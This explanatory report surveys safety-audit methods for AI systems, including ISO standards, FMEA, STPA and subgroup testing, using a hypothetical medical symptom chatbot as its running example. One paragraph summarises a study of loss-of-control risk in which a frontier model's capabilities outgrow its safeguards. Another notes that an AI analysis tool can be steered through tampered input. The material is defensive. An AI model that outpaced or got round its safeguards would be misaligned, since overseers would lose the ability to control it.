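The rigour of each requirement depends on the system's risk level, which may be minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. Organisations must shut down systems at the unacceptable level. The chatbot would count as high-risk because its failure could lead to deaths. However, some of the examples given for these levels classify technologies without regard to their use. Translation engines are listed as minimal risk, although a mistranslated dose could kill a patient.

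An auditor could rerun the benchmarks, read the red team's report and test whether a nurse can interrupt the chatbot. Corrêa and Mönig set no minimum score, though they expect regulators may later require one for high-risk systems. The benchmark they suggest for language models is general, so a good score would be little evidence that the chatbot can recognise a stroke.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for government officials who are buying AI systems. Before answering questions about safety, officials must explain why they prefer AI to a method without it and state whether the system could affect life-and-death decisions. A health ministry considering the chatbot would have to compare it with, for example, a telephone line staffed by nurses.

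The safety section is mostly about security. Four of its six main questions are about manipulation of the system, corruption of its data, and how the organisation would detect either. The other two cover testing before and after release, including the results of robustness tests and how often the organisation will repeat its testing. Officials then complete a table of possible harms. They grade each harm's gravity from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic", judge how likely it is and how far it could be remedied, and describe who would suffer it and for how long.

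A third party could check the test results but would find it harder to check the grades, which are predictions. The last entry in the table is the most useful for an auditor, because officials must describe the extreme cases that would justify stopping the system immediately. If the ministry wrote that it would suspend the chatbot after 20 missed emergencies in a month, that entry would already be a criterion.

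| Instrument | Who completes it | What a third party could verify | What mainly records that someone thought about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | The organisation that builds or uses the system | Certificates, red-team records, fall-back plans, warnings to users | Whether the organisation considered misuse, threats and the effects of continued learning |
| Corrêa and Mönig | Developers, with certification in mind | Benchmark results, red-team reports, working human controls | The choice of risk level and the analysis of broader effects |
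| UNESCO | Government buyers, with help from suppliers | Test results, testing schedule, stopping conditions if specific | Reasons for choosing AI, and predicted gravity and likelihood of harm |

Even the verifiable items often establish only that an activity took place. An auditor can confirm that a red team attacked the chatbot, for example, without learning whether the chatbot withstood the attack. The auditor can usually fix this by rewriting the question to specify a required result. "Did you define tested failsafe fallback plans?" could become "In 100 simulated outages, the chatbot displayed the emergency number within five seconds every time." The company can fail that criterion, and another auditor can repeat the test.

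Items that record only whether developers thought about a risk are still useful, because developers who have never considered misuse are unlikely to test for it. An auditor should treat these items as a source of questions, not as evidence of safety.

### How the ISO standards divide the work

A company that wants a certificate can turn to three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standards cover different parts of the work:

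- *ISO/IEC 42001* (2023) is about the organisation. It contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI.
- *ISO/IEC 42005* (2025) is about the effects of a particular AI system. It gives guidance on assessing how the system could affect people and society.
- *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) is about the certifiers. It contains requirements for the bodies that audit organisations against 42001.

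All three standards were available in 2026. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) reports that Europe and the United Kingdom adopted 42001 that year without changing its requirements. ISO (2025) lists the July 2025 edition of 42006 as the first, and the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) dates the publication of 42005 to 2025.

For the chatbot, an auditor working from 42001 would look at who is responsible for safety and how the company handles reports of bad advice. The company could use 42005 to write an assessment of how the chatbot might affect patients, and 42006 would govern the certifier's competence and consistency. IEC (2025) classifies management system certification as a third-party activity, so the company could not certify itself.

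This arrangement could also extend governance audits to small firms like the chatbot company, which the three-level scheme leaves out. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it, according to *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. The chatbot company could therefore seek a certificate even though it did not develop the language model.

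The certificate would show that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but not that the chatbot sends 99% of emergencies to urgent care. ISO says certifiers can also use 42006 within wider schemes for certifying products, but somebody would still have to write the product's safety criteria. The date of a certificate matters too. The AI Governance Handbook reports that the AI company Anthropic received a 42001 certificate in January 2025, six months before the rules for AI certifiers appeared.

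### An ethics-based audit in practice

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent this kind of organisational audit. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca had published five principles in November 2020: its AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial.

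AstraZeneca's five principles don't include a separate one for safety or non-maleficence. The closest is a promise, under accountability, to anticipate and mitigate unfavourable consequences. The company also wrote a compliance document that broke the principles into more concrete statements, such as "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor would struggle to find a breach of that statement, because it only commits the company to trying.

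An outside firm carried out the audit in the last quarter of 2021. It reviewed the company's overall governance and examined selected AI projects in depth, through interviews and documents. The auditors asked open-ended questions and followed up on the answers, because yes-or-no questions can turn an audit into box-ticking. They did not examine source code or datasets in detail or test any model's outputs. One employee, surprised by the focus on paperwork, said they didn't see what it had to do with AI.

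Most of the difficulties were organisational:

- *Deciding what counted as AI.* Some managers objected that their teams only used long-established statistics. AstraZeneca gave examples instead of a definition. A routine statistical test in data analysis was outside the rules, but an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial was inside them.
- *Finding the systems.* The company had no complete inventory of its AI, so the auditors relied on the business to help choose projects for close examination. A business could use that influence to steer auditors away from its weakest projects, though Mökander and Floridi do not report that AstraZeneca did so.
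- *Agreeing on risk.* Researchers mostly thought of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risks.
- *Examining suppliers.* Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how outside vendors had trained their systems. One employee had asked for a supplier's data without success.
- *Reaching the staff.* The company took more than six months to write its principles and another year to spread them. Some parts of it still did not know about the compliance document when the audit began.

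The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and it included no technical testing. AstraZeneca had also assigned about four full-time staff to AI governance during 2020 and 2021. A small chatbot company could not easily afford that much staff time, although its audit would cover fewer departments.

The audit led parts of the business to develop new procedures, and managers discussed the principles with their teams because they knew auditors were coming. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system became safer as a result, and they warn that an audit without technical tests cannot verify a system's effects over time. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

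### Objections to testing principles

Mittelstadt argues, among other criticisms of AI principles, that broad agreement on words such as "fairness" hides political disagreement about what they mean. In an audit, the developer and the auditor may understand the same principle differently. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem from the developer's side, where guidelines explained what AI should be like but rarely how to build it. The paper cites a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical help with ethical questions.

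Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, respond by adding principles to the VCIO scheme, between values and criteria. They do so because values such as well-being describe desirable states, while principles guide how people act. They applied the extended scheme to a robot that surveys radiation hazards and to software that swaps faces in images. They conclude that developers can use the same general scheme for different systems but have to adapt the details to each use.

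Checkable criteria are a good answer to the charge that the principle is vague. "The chatbot sends at least 99% of true emergencies to urgent care" is testable once the auditor has defined its terms. But choosing 99% is a moral judgement that no test can settle. Morley and colleagues warn of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks principles that justify what it already does. A company can do the same with thresholds by testing its chatbot first and then setting the standard just below the result. The auditor can prevent this by publishing the criterion and the reasons for it before the test.

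Luke Munn criticized AI principles more broadly in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), calling them meaningless, isolated and toothless. He called them isolated because the industry and its engineers' education largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Specific criteria answer the charge that the principles are meaningless. AstraZeneca's experience partly answers the charge that they are isolated, since the prospect of an audit made managers discuss principles they might otherwise have ignored.

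The criticism that audLits are toothless is valid for voluntary self-assessment, because a company that gives poor answers to ALTAI's questions doesn't have to tell anyone. The criticism is weaker when someone else controls something the company wants. A certifier can refuse a certificate, and UNESCO suggests that governments use its assessment to choose suppliers and write contracts. In such a contract, the ministry could make payment conditional on meeting the 99% criterion.

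In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) make the more philosophical objection that it is hard to understand, even in theory, what it would mean for an algorithm to "embed" a principle, because an auditor has no part of the algorithm to point to. They would judge AI by its effect on people's capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be. The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A technology expands capabilities only under the right conditions, which the literature calls conversion factors. For example, a bicycle is useful in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but of little use in a desert.

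Ratti and Graves's main example is an American algorithm that predicted patients' health risks from their past medical spending. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Ratti and Graves explain that spending indicates need only among people who already have access to healthcare, and that the designers had taken this conversion factor for granted.

The proposed internal audit has four steps. The developers document how they built the system, and software then searches the documents for passages that involve conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists analyse those passages and then meet the developers to discuss changes to the design.

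The objection is right that non-maleficence can't be found in a chatbot's code, but auditors can test what the chatbot does, much as engineers test a bridge's safety by measuring how much weight it will bear. Ratti and Graves face a similar difficulty, since they acknowledge that conversion factors exist in the world and not in algorithms. They look for traces of these factors in the data and in the designers' assumptions, and an auditor who starts from a principle can do the same. Their approach doesn't supply a threshold either. They note that Nussbaum requires a minimum level of each central capability but doesn't make clear what that level is.

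Their approach does expose a weakness in the 99% criterion, which counts a case as a success once the chatbot advises urgent care. That advice does little for a user who has no transport, cannot afford an ambulance or does not understand the language of the reply. An auditor could add a criterion that the chatbot ask whether the user can get to a hospital and, if not, offer another way to get help.

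## Identifying how a system could cause harm

A criterion covers only the harms its writer thought of. The chatbot could send 99% of emergencies to urgent care and still give the advice too late, or give dangerous advice about medicines, which the criterion doesn't mention. Before testing, an auditor therefore lists the ways the system could cause harm and decides which to test first. Most methods for making this list come from safety engineering, and specialists disagree about how well they suit AI.

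### Faults, failures and failure modes

AI researchers have borrowed terms from safety engineering without always keeping their meanings, as Khlaaf complained in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Her definitions follow an international software standard. An *error* is a human mistake or an incorrect state of the system, and a *fault* is the result of that error in the software. A *failure* happens when the system cannot do what it should within its specified limits. A *failure mode* is the form the failure takes.

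Suppose a developer writing the chatbot's instructions forgets that people often mistake heart attacks for indigestion. Because of this error, the instructions lack a question about pain in the arm or jaw, which is the fault. A man having a heart attack types that he has bad indigestion, and the chatbot tells him to wait, which is the failure. The failure mode is "advises waiting when a user describes a heart attack as indigestion".

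A fault can stay in the software for months if no user triggers it. An auditor can test for a failure mode without finding the fault behind it, which helps when the fault is somewhere inside a language model that nobody fully understands. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure mode as a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions. By that description, one bad answer doesn't establish a failure mode, so the auditor has to look for a pattern.

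Khlaaf also warns against confusing safety with *value alignment*, the aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. She argues that, to an engineer, alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system could do to others even while it meets its requirements. For example, a chatbot might reduce unnecessary hospital visits, as the company, its users and the health ministry all wanted, but also discourage borderline patients from seeking care they needed.

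Khlaaf argues that even well-intentioned specifications produce hazards that nobody foresaw, so a separate search for harm is necessary. This answers a possible objection from defenders of alignment, who could say that such a chatbot was never properly aligned because nobody wanted borderline patients to stay home. The auditor therefore lists harms the chatbot could cause when it works as intended as well as when it malfunctions.

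She would begin that search by describing the system's *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system should work. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city. The chatbot's domain might cover adults who type their own symptoms in English and live near an ambulance service. A father asking about his baby falls outside it, so the auditor adds his case to the list. A general-purpose language model has no such boundary, and Khlaaf recommends a separate assessment for each use.

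### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, first in military technology and later in the Apollo programme. The result is a table with an entry for each failure mode. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the usual columns:

- *Function* is something the system should do, such as recognising emergencies.
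- *Failure mode* is a way that function could go wrong. The analyst considers a complete loss of the function, a partial loss, too much of it, and unintended behaviour. The chatbot might give no advice, miss emergencies that users describe in slang, send healthy people to hospital, or recommend a dose of a drug.
- *Effect* is the consequence, with a severity score from 1 to 10.
- *Cause* is the reason for the failure, with an occurrence score from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).
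- *Control* is whatever might catch the failure, with a detection score from 1 (almost certain to catch it) to 10 (almost certain to miss it).
- *Risk priority number* is the product of the three scores, from 1 to 1,000.
- *Action* is what the team should do about the failure, starting with the highest numbers.

The detection scale is easy to reverse by accident. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) assigns a score of 10 to the failures people are most likely to detect, which would give easily caught problems higher priority.

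Two entries for the chatbot might look like this:

| Column | Missed emergency | Needless hospital visit |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Recognise emergencies | Recognise minor illness |
| Failure mode | Advises waiting when a user describes a heart attack as indigestion | Advises hospital for ordinary indigestion |
| Effect and severity | Heart damage or death: 10 | Lost time, expense, worry and longer queues: 3 |
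| Cause and occurrence | No question about pain in the arm or jaw: 2 | Overcautious instructions: 8 |
| Control and detection | Staff read a small sample of conversations: 8 | Some users complain: 7 |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 | 3 × 8 × 7 = 168 |
| Action | Add the missing question | Ask more questions before advising hospital |

By these numbers, the company should deal with needless hospital visits before heart attacks.

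### Why the lesser harm ranks first

The scores are *ordinal*: they rank outcomes without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three and a third times as bad. Multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. The needless visit ranks slightly ahead because its occurrence score is four times the other entry's, which outweighs a severity score less than a third as high.

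Any numbers that keep the outcomes in the same order describe severity equally well. If the auditor squared the severity scores, death would still score higher than a wasted afternoon, but the products would become 1,600 for the missed emergency and 504 for the needless visit. Because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, it is not evidence about risk.

The occurrence scores also understate the difference in frequency. Each month, the chatbot misses ten emergencies and causes 4,950 needless visits, so needless visits are 495 times as common, whereas the scores make them look only four times as common. Whether one missed emergency is worse than 495 needless visits is a moral question, and by multiplying the scores, the company answers it without anyone noticing.

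Small disagreements between auditors can also change the ranking. If a second auditor expected complaints to catch slightly more of the needless visits and scored detection at 6, the product would fall to 144 and the order would reverse.

Liu and colleagues address part of the problem by using the number only to rank risks and to compare one audit with the next. In their view, it does not measure safety, and auditors should not invent a cut-off below which a risk is acceptable. This prevents a company from calling a score of 160 "safe", but it doesn't correct the ranking.

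A better correction is to leave the most severe outcomes out of the calculation. Liu and colleagues ask the auditor to define in advance any events so severe that they should never occur, such as surgery on the wrong limb. An auditor who put these events at the top of the list, whatever the product of their scores, would address the heart attack first. The auditor can then sort the remaining failure modes by severity and use the other two scores only to order failures of similar severity.

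Some auditors change the scores. In an audit of software that detects hip fractures, the team dropped the detection score because staff could not easily catch most of the failures, so nearly all would have received the same score. That simplifies the table but would not help here, since 10 × 2 (20) is still lower than 3 × 8 (24). Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, recommend a chart that labels each combination of likelihood and severity as high, mid or low. The people drawing the chart can label any plausible death as high, and they have to do so openly.

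Khlaaf's deeper objection is that FMEA was the wrong tool to borrow. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts wear out at random but at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until someone changes the design. An occurrence score for the chatbot therefore depends heavily on how often users create those conditions. If the company launched the chatbot in a region where people commonly describe chest pain as indigestion, the score could rise from 2 to 8 without any change to the software.

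This objection is strong against anyone who reads the scores as failure rates, but weaker against Liu and colleagues. They use FMEA mainly to prompt critical thinking about what could go wrong, and they acknowledge that its results can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. Khlaaf also objects that FMEA covers defects in single components and misses problems that emerge from the whole system. She recommends broader methods, including a US military standard for system safety and the method described next.

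### When no part has failed

In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a model of accidents in which safety is a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. She and John Thomas turned it into system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). An analyst applying it to the chatbot would take four steps:

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* A loss is damage to something people value, such as life, privacy or time. One hazard here is a user with an emergency staying at home. The analyst also marks which parts of the system the company can control.
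2. *Draw the control structure.* This diagram shows who directs whom and what information comes back. The company instructs the chatbot, the chatbot advises the user, and the user describes symptoms in return. The diagram would reveal that the company never learns what happened to the user afterwards.
3. *Find unsafe control actions.* The analyst takes each instruction or piece of advice and considers four ways it could be unsafe. The chatbot might fail to advise urgent care, advise it when nobody needs it, advise it too late, or withdraw the advice too soon because the user reports feeling a little better.
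4. *Write loss scenarios.* These explain how each unsafe action could come about, for example through missing feedback or a user's false belief about what the chatbot can do.

The method is most useful when a system can cause harm even though every part does its job. Suppose the chatbot tells a woman with signs of appendicitis to see a doctor today. The company's booking page then offers her the first free appointment, which is tomorrow morning. She accepts it because she assumes that the chatbot and the booking page work together. An analyst who checked the functions one at a time might find nothing wrong, since the advice was right, the page showed accurate times, and she followed the instructions on her screen.

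Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, looked for ways that three real projects, two of them medical, could cause harm. One was a Dutch system to warn doctors when premature babies may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor makes the final decision, but if the hospital requires doctors to use the alerts, the software partly controls what they do. A doctor who doesn't understand the reason for an alarm could also order the wrong test, even if the alarm was correct.

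The other medical project was Canadian software that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient through an automatic pump. The software makes the decision itself, with no person in between. The same analysis therefore has to cover AI systems that act as advisers and those that act as controllers, and Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA to allow for this. They also added scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. These checks are a reasonable test of whether the listed hazards are plausible, but they don't reliably show whether any are missing.

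*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most advanced AI models and shows how to turn a hazard into constraints. The hazard is that a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. Reversing it gives the first constraint, that the safeguards must always match the model's capabilities. If they don't, a second constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The chatbot company could similarly require that when its supplier updates the language model, the new version answers no patients until the company has repeated its tests.

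### Asking who could be hurt

FMEA starts from what a system should do, and STPA from what people could lose. The auditing firm ORCAA starts from the concerns of the people affected, which it records in a table called the Ethical Matrix, adapted from the bioethicist Ben Mepham's work. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, each row is a group that the system affects and each column is a concern. The auditors fill in the columns by asking members of each group, in plain language, how the system could fail or benefit them. They split a group into separate rows if some of its members have different concerns.

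The auditors then colour each cell. Red means that the group could suffer grave harm or that the system would break a firm rule, such as a law. Yellow means a lesser worry, and green means that the system serves the group well. The colour takes account of how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. For the symptom chatbot, part of the matrix might look like this:

| Group | Missed emergency | Needless hospital visit | Free advice at any hour |
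|---|---|---|---|
| Users with an emergency | Red | No concern | Green |
| Users with a minor illness | No concern | Yellow | Green |
| Other hospital patients | No concern | Yellow, or red if delays become dangerous | No concern |
| The company | Red, if it would lose the public's trust | Yellow | Green |

The article applies the matrix to Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew in May 2023. Tessa had given users diet advice, including recommending a "safe daily calorie deficit". Such advice might be harmless to many people, but it could make an eating disorder worse. The article gives users with eating disorders their own row in the matrix and marks harmful advice to them in red. An FMEA entry for "gives accurate diet information" could easily have left out this harm.

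The article argues that such an audit could have prevented the failure. That is plausible, but the matrix was made after the event, and its creators imagined the groups' concerns instead of interviewing anyone. A matrix also depends on who takes part, and it shows who could be harmed but not how the failure would happen. An auditor could use it to find the most serious harms and then use FMEA or STPA to trace their causes.

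### How many hazards each method finds

In their 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same text-to-image system, software that makes pictures from written descriptions. They examined three stages:

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
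| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are weak evidence about which method is more thorough. The same person led all six analyses, spent 10 to 12 hours on each, and did not try to make the lists complete. The entries also aren't equivalent, since one failure mode might correspond to several unsafe actions.

Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English words, including those that particular social groups use. Only STPA identified certain problems between teams. For example, the ethics team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to act on them.

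Sulaman (2017) compared the two methods on a system that helps cars avoid collisions and found that they gave similar results. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 survey, compares ordinary STPA with an extended version that also covers how developers train a model and what happens inside it. It reports that the extended version revealed more hazards, causes and remedies but was more complex and took longer. The survey describes the additional findings as expected, because an analyst who examines more control actions will usually find more that could go wrong.

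A trial at Google comes closer to measuring practical value. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes how two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a Google service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight and concerns service reliability, so it is only indirect evidence about harm from AI.

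None of these comparisons shows how many hazards the methods missed. Rismani and colleagues point out that lists of hazards are hard to validate because they predict events that have not yet happened. An auditor with enough time should probably use FMEA for the chatbot's individual functions and STPA for its interactions with users, suppliers and hospitals.

### Failure modes of language models and agents

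Newer studies collect failures that have already occurred, so auditors can start from real cases as well as imagined ones. Most of these studies concern *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and use other software to do so. The chatbot would become an agent if it could book appointments and send notes to a doctor.

An average score leaves out information an auditor needs about a system's failures. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) gives the example of a model with a 75% success rate, which does not show whether the failures are random or systematic, recoverable or catastrophic. The study instead examines step-by-step records of what agents did. A survey, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), similarly calls for reports on how severe failures are, because a task timing out is much less serious than a leak of private data.

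*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures by where they appear. Applied to a chatbot that books appointments, its three groups might include these examples:

- *Reasoning*: the chatbot overlooks the user's earlier statement that she takes blood thinners.
- *Control flow*: it ends the conversation before she has answered its last question.
- *Action*: it recommends an appointment today but sends the booking software the wrong date.

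One mistake can lead to others, so the mistake people notice may be far from its cause. For example, if the chatbot overlooks the blood thinners, the first visible sign may be a routine appointment for someone who needed an ambulance.

The largest of these collections, in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), draws on 397 failures from published research and 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. It classifies each failure by type, stage of the task and ability involved. Programmers mostly report software that doesn't work, so the collection probably contains few cases in which the software ran smoothly but hurt a member of the public. An auditor could use it to fill in the failure modes for the booking function, but would need medical experts to do the same for the advice.

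When several agents work together, failures can also arise between them. One agent might mark a case "urgent", meaning within the hour, and pass it to a scheduling agent that treats "urgent" as within the week. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes typical arrangements of agents and the failures most likely in each, so an organisation can find the arrangement closest to its own.

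Language models can also help with STPA, which takes a lot of skilled labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model does much of the analysis, and then applies STPA to the tool itself. It found that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors, and that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system being analysed. An auditor who uses such a tool should therefore check its output and record which model produced it.

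### Where the list fits in an audit

Raji and colleagues built FMEA into a five-stage framework for internal audits of products before release. During *scoping*, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles apply. During *mapping*, they identify the people and components involved and begin the FMEA. In *artifact collection*, they gather documents about the data and the model. They then use the FMEA's ranking to guide the *testing*, and revise the ranking in light of the results. During *reflection*, they complete the risk analysis and agree on remedies with the engineers.

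The framework's main example is an invented company whose principles include "Safety & Non-Maleficence". One client wants software that screens reports of child abuse. The first list of failure modes shows that either kind of error could threaten that principle, because a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The company might therefore delay or cancel the project. A second client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles. Less is at stake, but the booth's list of failure modes shows that it could exclude autistic people and others who express emotion differently.

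Liu and colleagues adapted this framework to medicine. Their version assigns work both to developers, who can change the system, and to hospitals or clinicians, who can usually change only how they use it:

1. *Scoping.* The auditors state the system's intended use and the effect it should have on patients, and name any outcomes that must never occur.
2. *Mapping.* They chart the AI system and the medical task around it, including what happens before and after the system gives its answer. They use FMEA to list and rank the risks.
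3. *Artifact collection.* They gather the data, the model or access to it, and earlier evaluations. Full training data is a low priority, because errors in training often bear little relation to errors in use.
4. *Testing.* They examine known errors, compare groups of patients and try difficult cases.
5. *Reflection.* They decide what to do about the risks. Developers might retrain the model, while a hospital might add human checks, limit the system's use or withdraw it.
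6. *After the audit.* They report the results and plan the next audit.

For the chatbot, mapping the task around the system would include the booking page and the hospital queue. This partly answers the complaint that FMEA looks at components in isolation. Liu and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the system reached it through a flawed process, because the same process is likely to produce wrong answers later. If the chatbot recognised heart attacks only when users wrote in complete sentences, the auditors would record a problem even if it had answered every test case correctly so far.

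### What practitioners think of the methods

For their 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for about ten. The interviewees had no expertise in safety engineering, and only two were engineers. The results are therefore first impressions, mostly from people who would advise on or manage such an analysis.

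They agreed strongly that both methods would bring structure to work that was often improvised. Several already did something like FMEA. Their main criticism of FMEA was that it took little account of the social setting, so the analyst would have to know who would use a system and how. They liked that STPA starts from people's values and losses, but some feared that a diagram of controls and feedback would oversimplify social relationships.

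Scoring was also difficult. One researcher said that with a serious ethical concern "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely", so an occurrence score would be a guess. Interviewees also wondered whose losses to count when the company's interests differed from those of its users. For the chatbot, a severity score for "needless hospital visit" would depend on whether the auditor considered the company, the user or the other patients in the queue.

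The greatest obstacles were organisational. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk analysis can delay a launch. One product manager said the methods were so different from the existing engineering culture that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Interviewees expected STPA to be harder to introduce because it was less familiar and required more cooperation between teams.

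Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can settle whether a product is good for society, a limit that more staff or training would not remove. Their example is software that classifies people by gender. An analyst could make it slightly safer without addressing the objection that nobody should automate the task.

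## Testing systems that predict or classify

For some failure modes on the auditor's list, someone can establish the right answer, such as whether a hip is broken or whether a patient develops sepsis. The auditor can collect cases with known answers, run the system on them and count its errors. A system that makes few errors overall may still fail for a particular group of people, and one that works in one hospital may fail in another.

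### Measures of error

The symptom chatbot becomes a simple classifier if the auditor looks only at whether it advises urgent care. Four measures are common:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags. The chatbot sends 990 of 1,000 emergencies to urgent care, so its sensitivity is 99%.
- *Specificity* is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. The chatbot needlessly sends 4,950 of 99,000 people to hospital, so its specificity is 95%.
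- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Only 990 of the 5,940 people the chatbot sends to hospital have an emergency, which is about 17%.
- *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to systems that give a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect system 1.

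Positive predictive value depends on how common the true cases are. Auditors often build test sets in which half the cases are true, because true cases are scarce in ordinary use. In such a set, the same chatbot would have a positive predictive value of about 95%, and a company that advertised this figure would badly mislead a hospital about how many of the chatbot's alarms are false.

### How an average hides a dangerous group

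Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, describes medical software that does well in early tests but disappoints in clinics. American breast-screening programmes widely adopted computer-aided detection in the 1990s and 2000s after promising tests, but it brought no clinical benefit and may have harmed patients.

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues looked for hidden weaknesses in a model that detects hip fractures on emergency department X-rays. They tested it against five radiologists on 200 cases with fractures and 200 without, according to Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model*. The model's AUC was 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. In external validation, which tests whether a model works in a new setting, its AUC was 0.980 on a separate set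 of images. The team then audited the model's mistakes and found that it erred more often on abnormal bones, such as those deformed by Paget's disease.

As with the chatbot's second-language users, failures in such a small group barely change the average. If four of the 200 fractures had been in diseased bones and the model had missed all four, it could still have caught 98% of fractures overall. A radiologist relying on that figure would have no reason to take extra care with patients with diseased bones, who most needed it.

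Auditors have several ways to find such groups. In *error analysis*, they read through the system's mistakes and look for features the cases share. Any handful of mistakes will share some feature by chance, so auditors need to test any pattern they find on new cases.

*Subgroup testing* measures a model's errors separately for groups defined in advance by traits such as age, sex or first language. It works only if the data records who belongs to which group. A set of X-rays labelled "fracture" or "no fracture" may not record which patients have Paget's disease. Oakden-Rayner and three co-authors use the term *hidden stratification* for the problem that arises when a single label covers several kinds of case and the model does much worse on one of them.

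*Stress testing* uses deliberately difficult inputs. An auditor could describe the same heart attack to the chatbot in textbook terms, in slang, with spelling mistakes and as bad indigestion, and check whether the advice stays the same. This can show that a failure happens but not how often, because the auditor chose the cases for their difficulty.

The hip-fracture audit took place before clinical use, when a hospital can still use such findings to change how it introduces a model. For instance, it could exclude patients with known bone disease from the first trial. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues recommended audits to help researchers design safe clinical tests.

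### How many cases are enough

The most serious failures are often rare, and a test in which none occurs proves less than it seems to. Suppose the chatbot misses a proportion *p* of emergencies. The probability that it handles *n* independent emergencies without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, the auditor sets this probability at 5%:

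**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

If the chatbot misses none of *n* test emergencies, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for medical trials. When *n* is above about 30, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the "rule of three." After 100 emergencies without a miss, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the chatbot misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 emergencies without a miss, or about 475 if it misses one.

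A good system can easily fail this test. A chatbot that misses one emergency in 200 has half the miss rate the criterion allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. A larger test of about 1,050 emergencies is fairer because the auditor can allow five misses, and the same chatbot would pass more than half the time.

The rule also applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age and gender groups in drug trials. One in ten of the chatbot's emergencies involves someone writing in a second language, so a random sample of 300 emergencies would include only about 30 from this group. Even if the chatbot handled all 30 correctly, it could still miss up to 10% of the group's emergencies. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the auditor needs about 300 emergencies from second-language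 writers alone.

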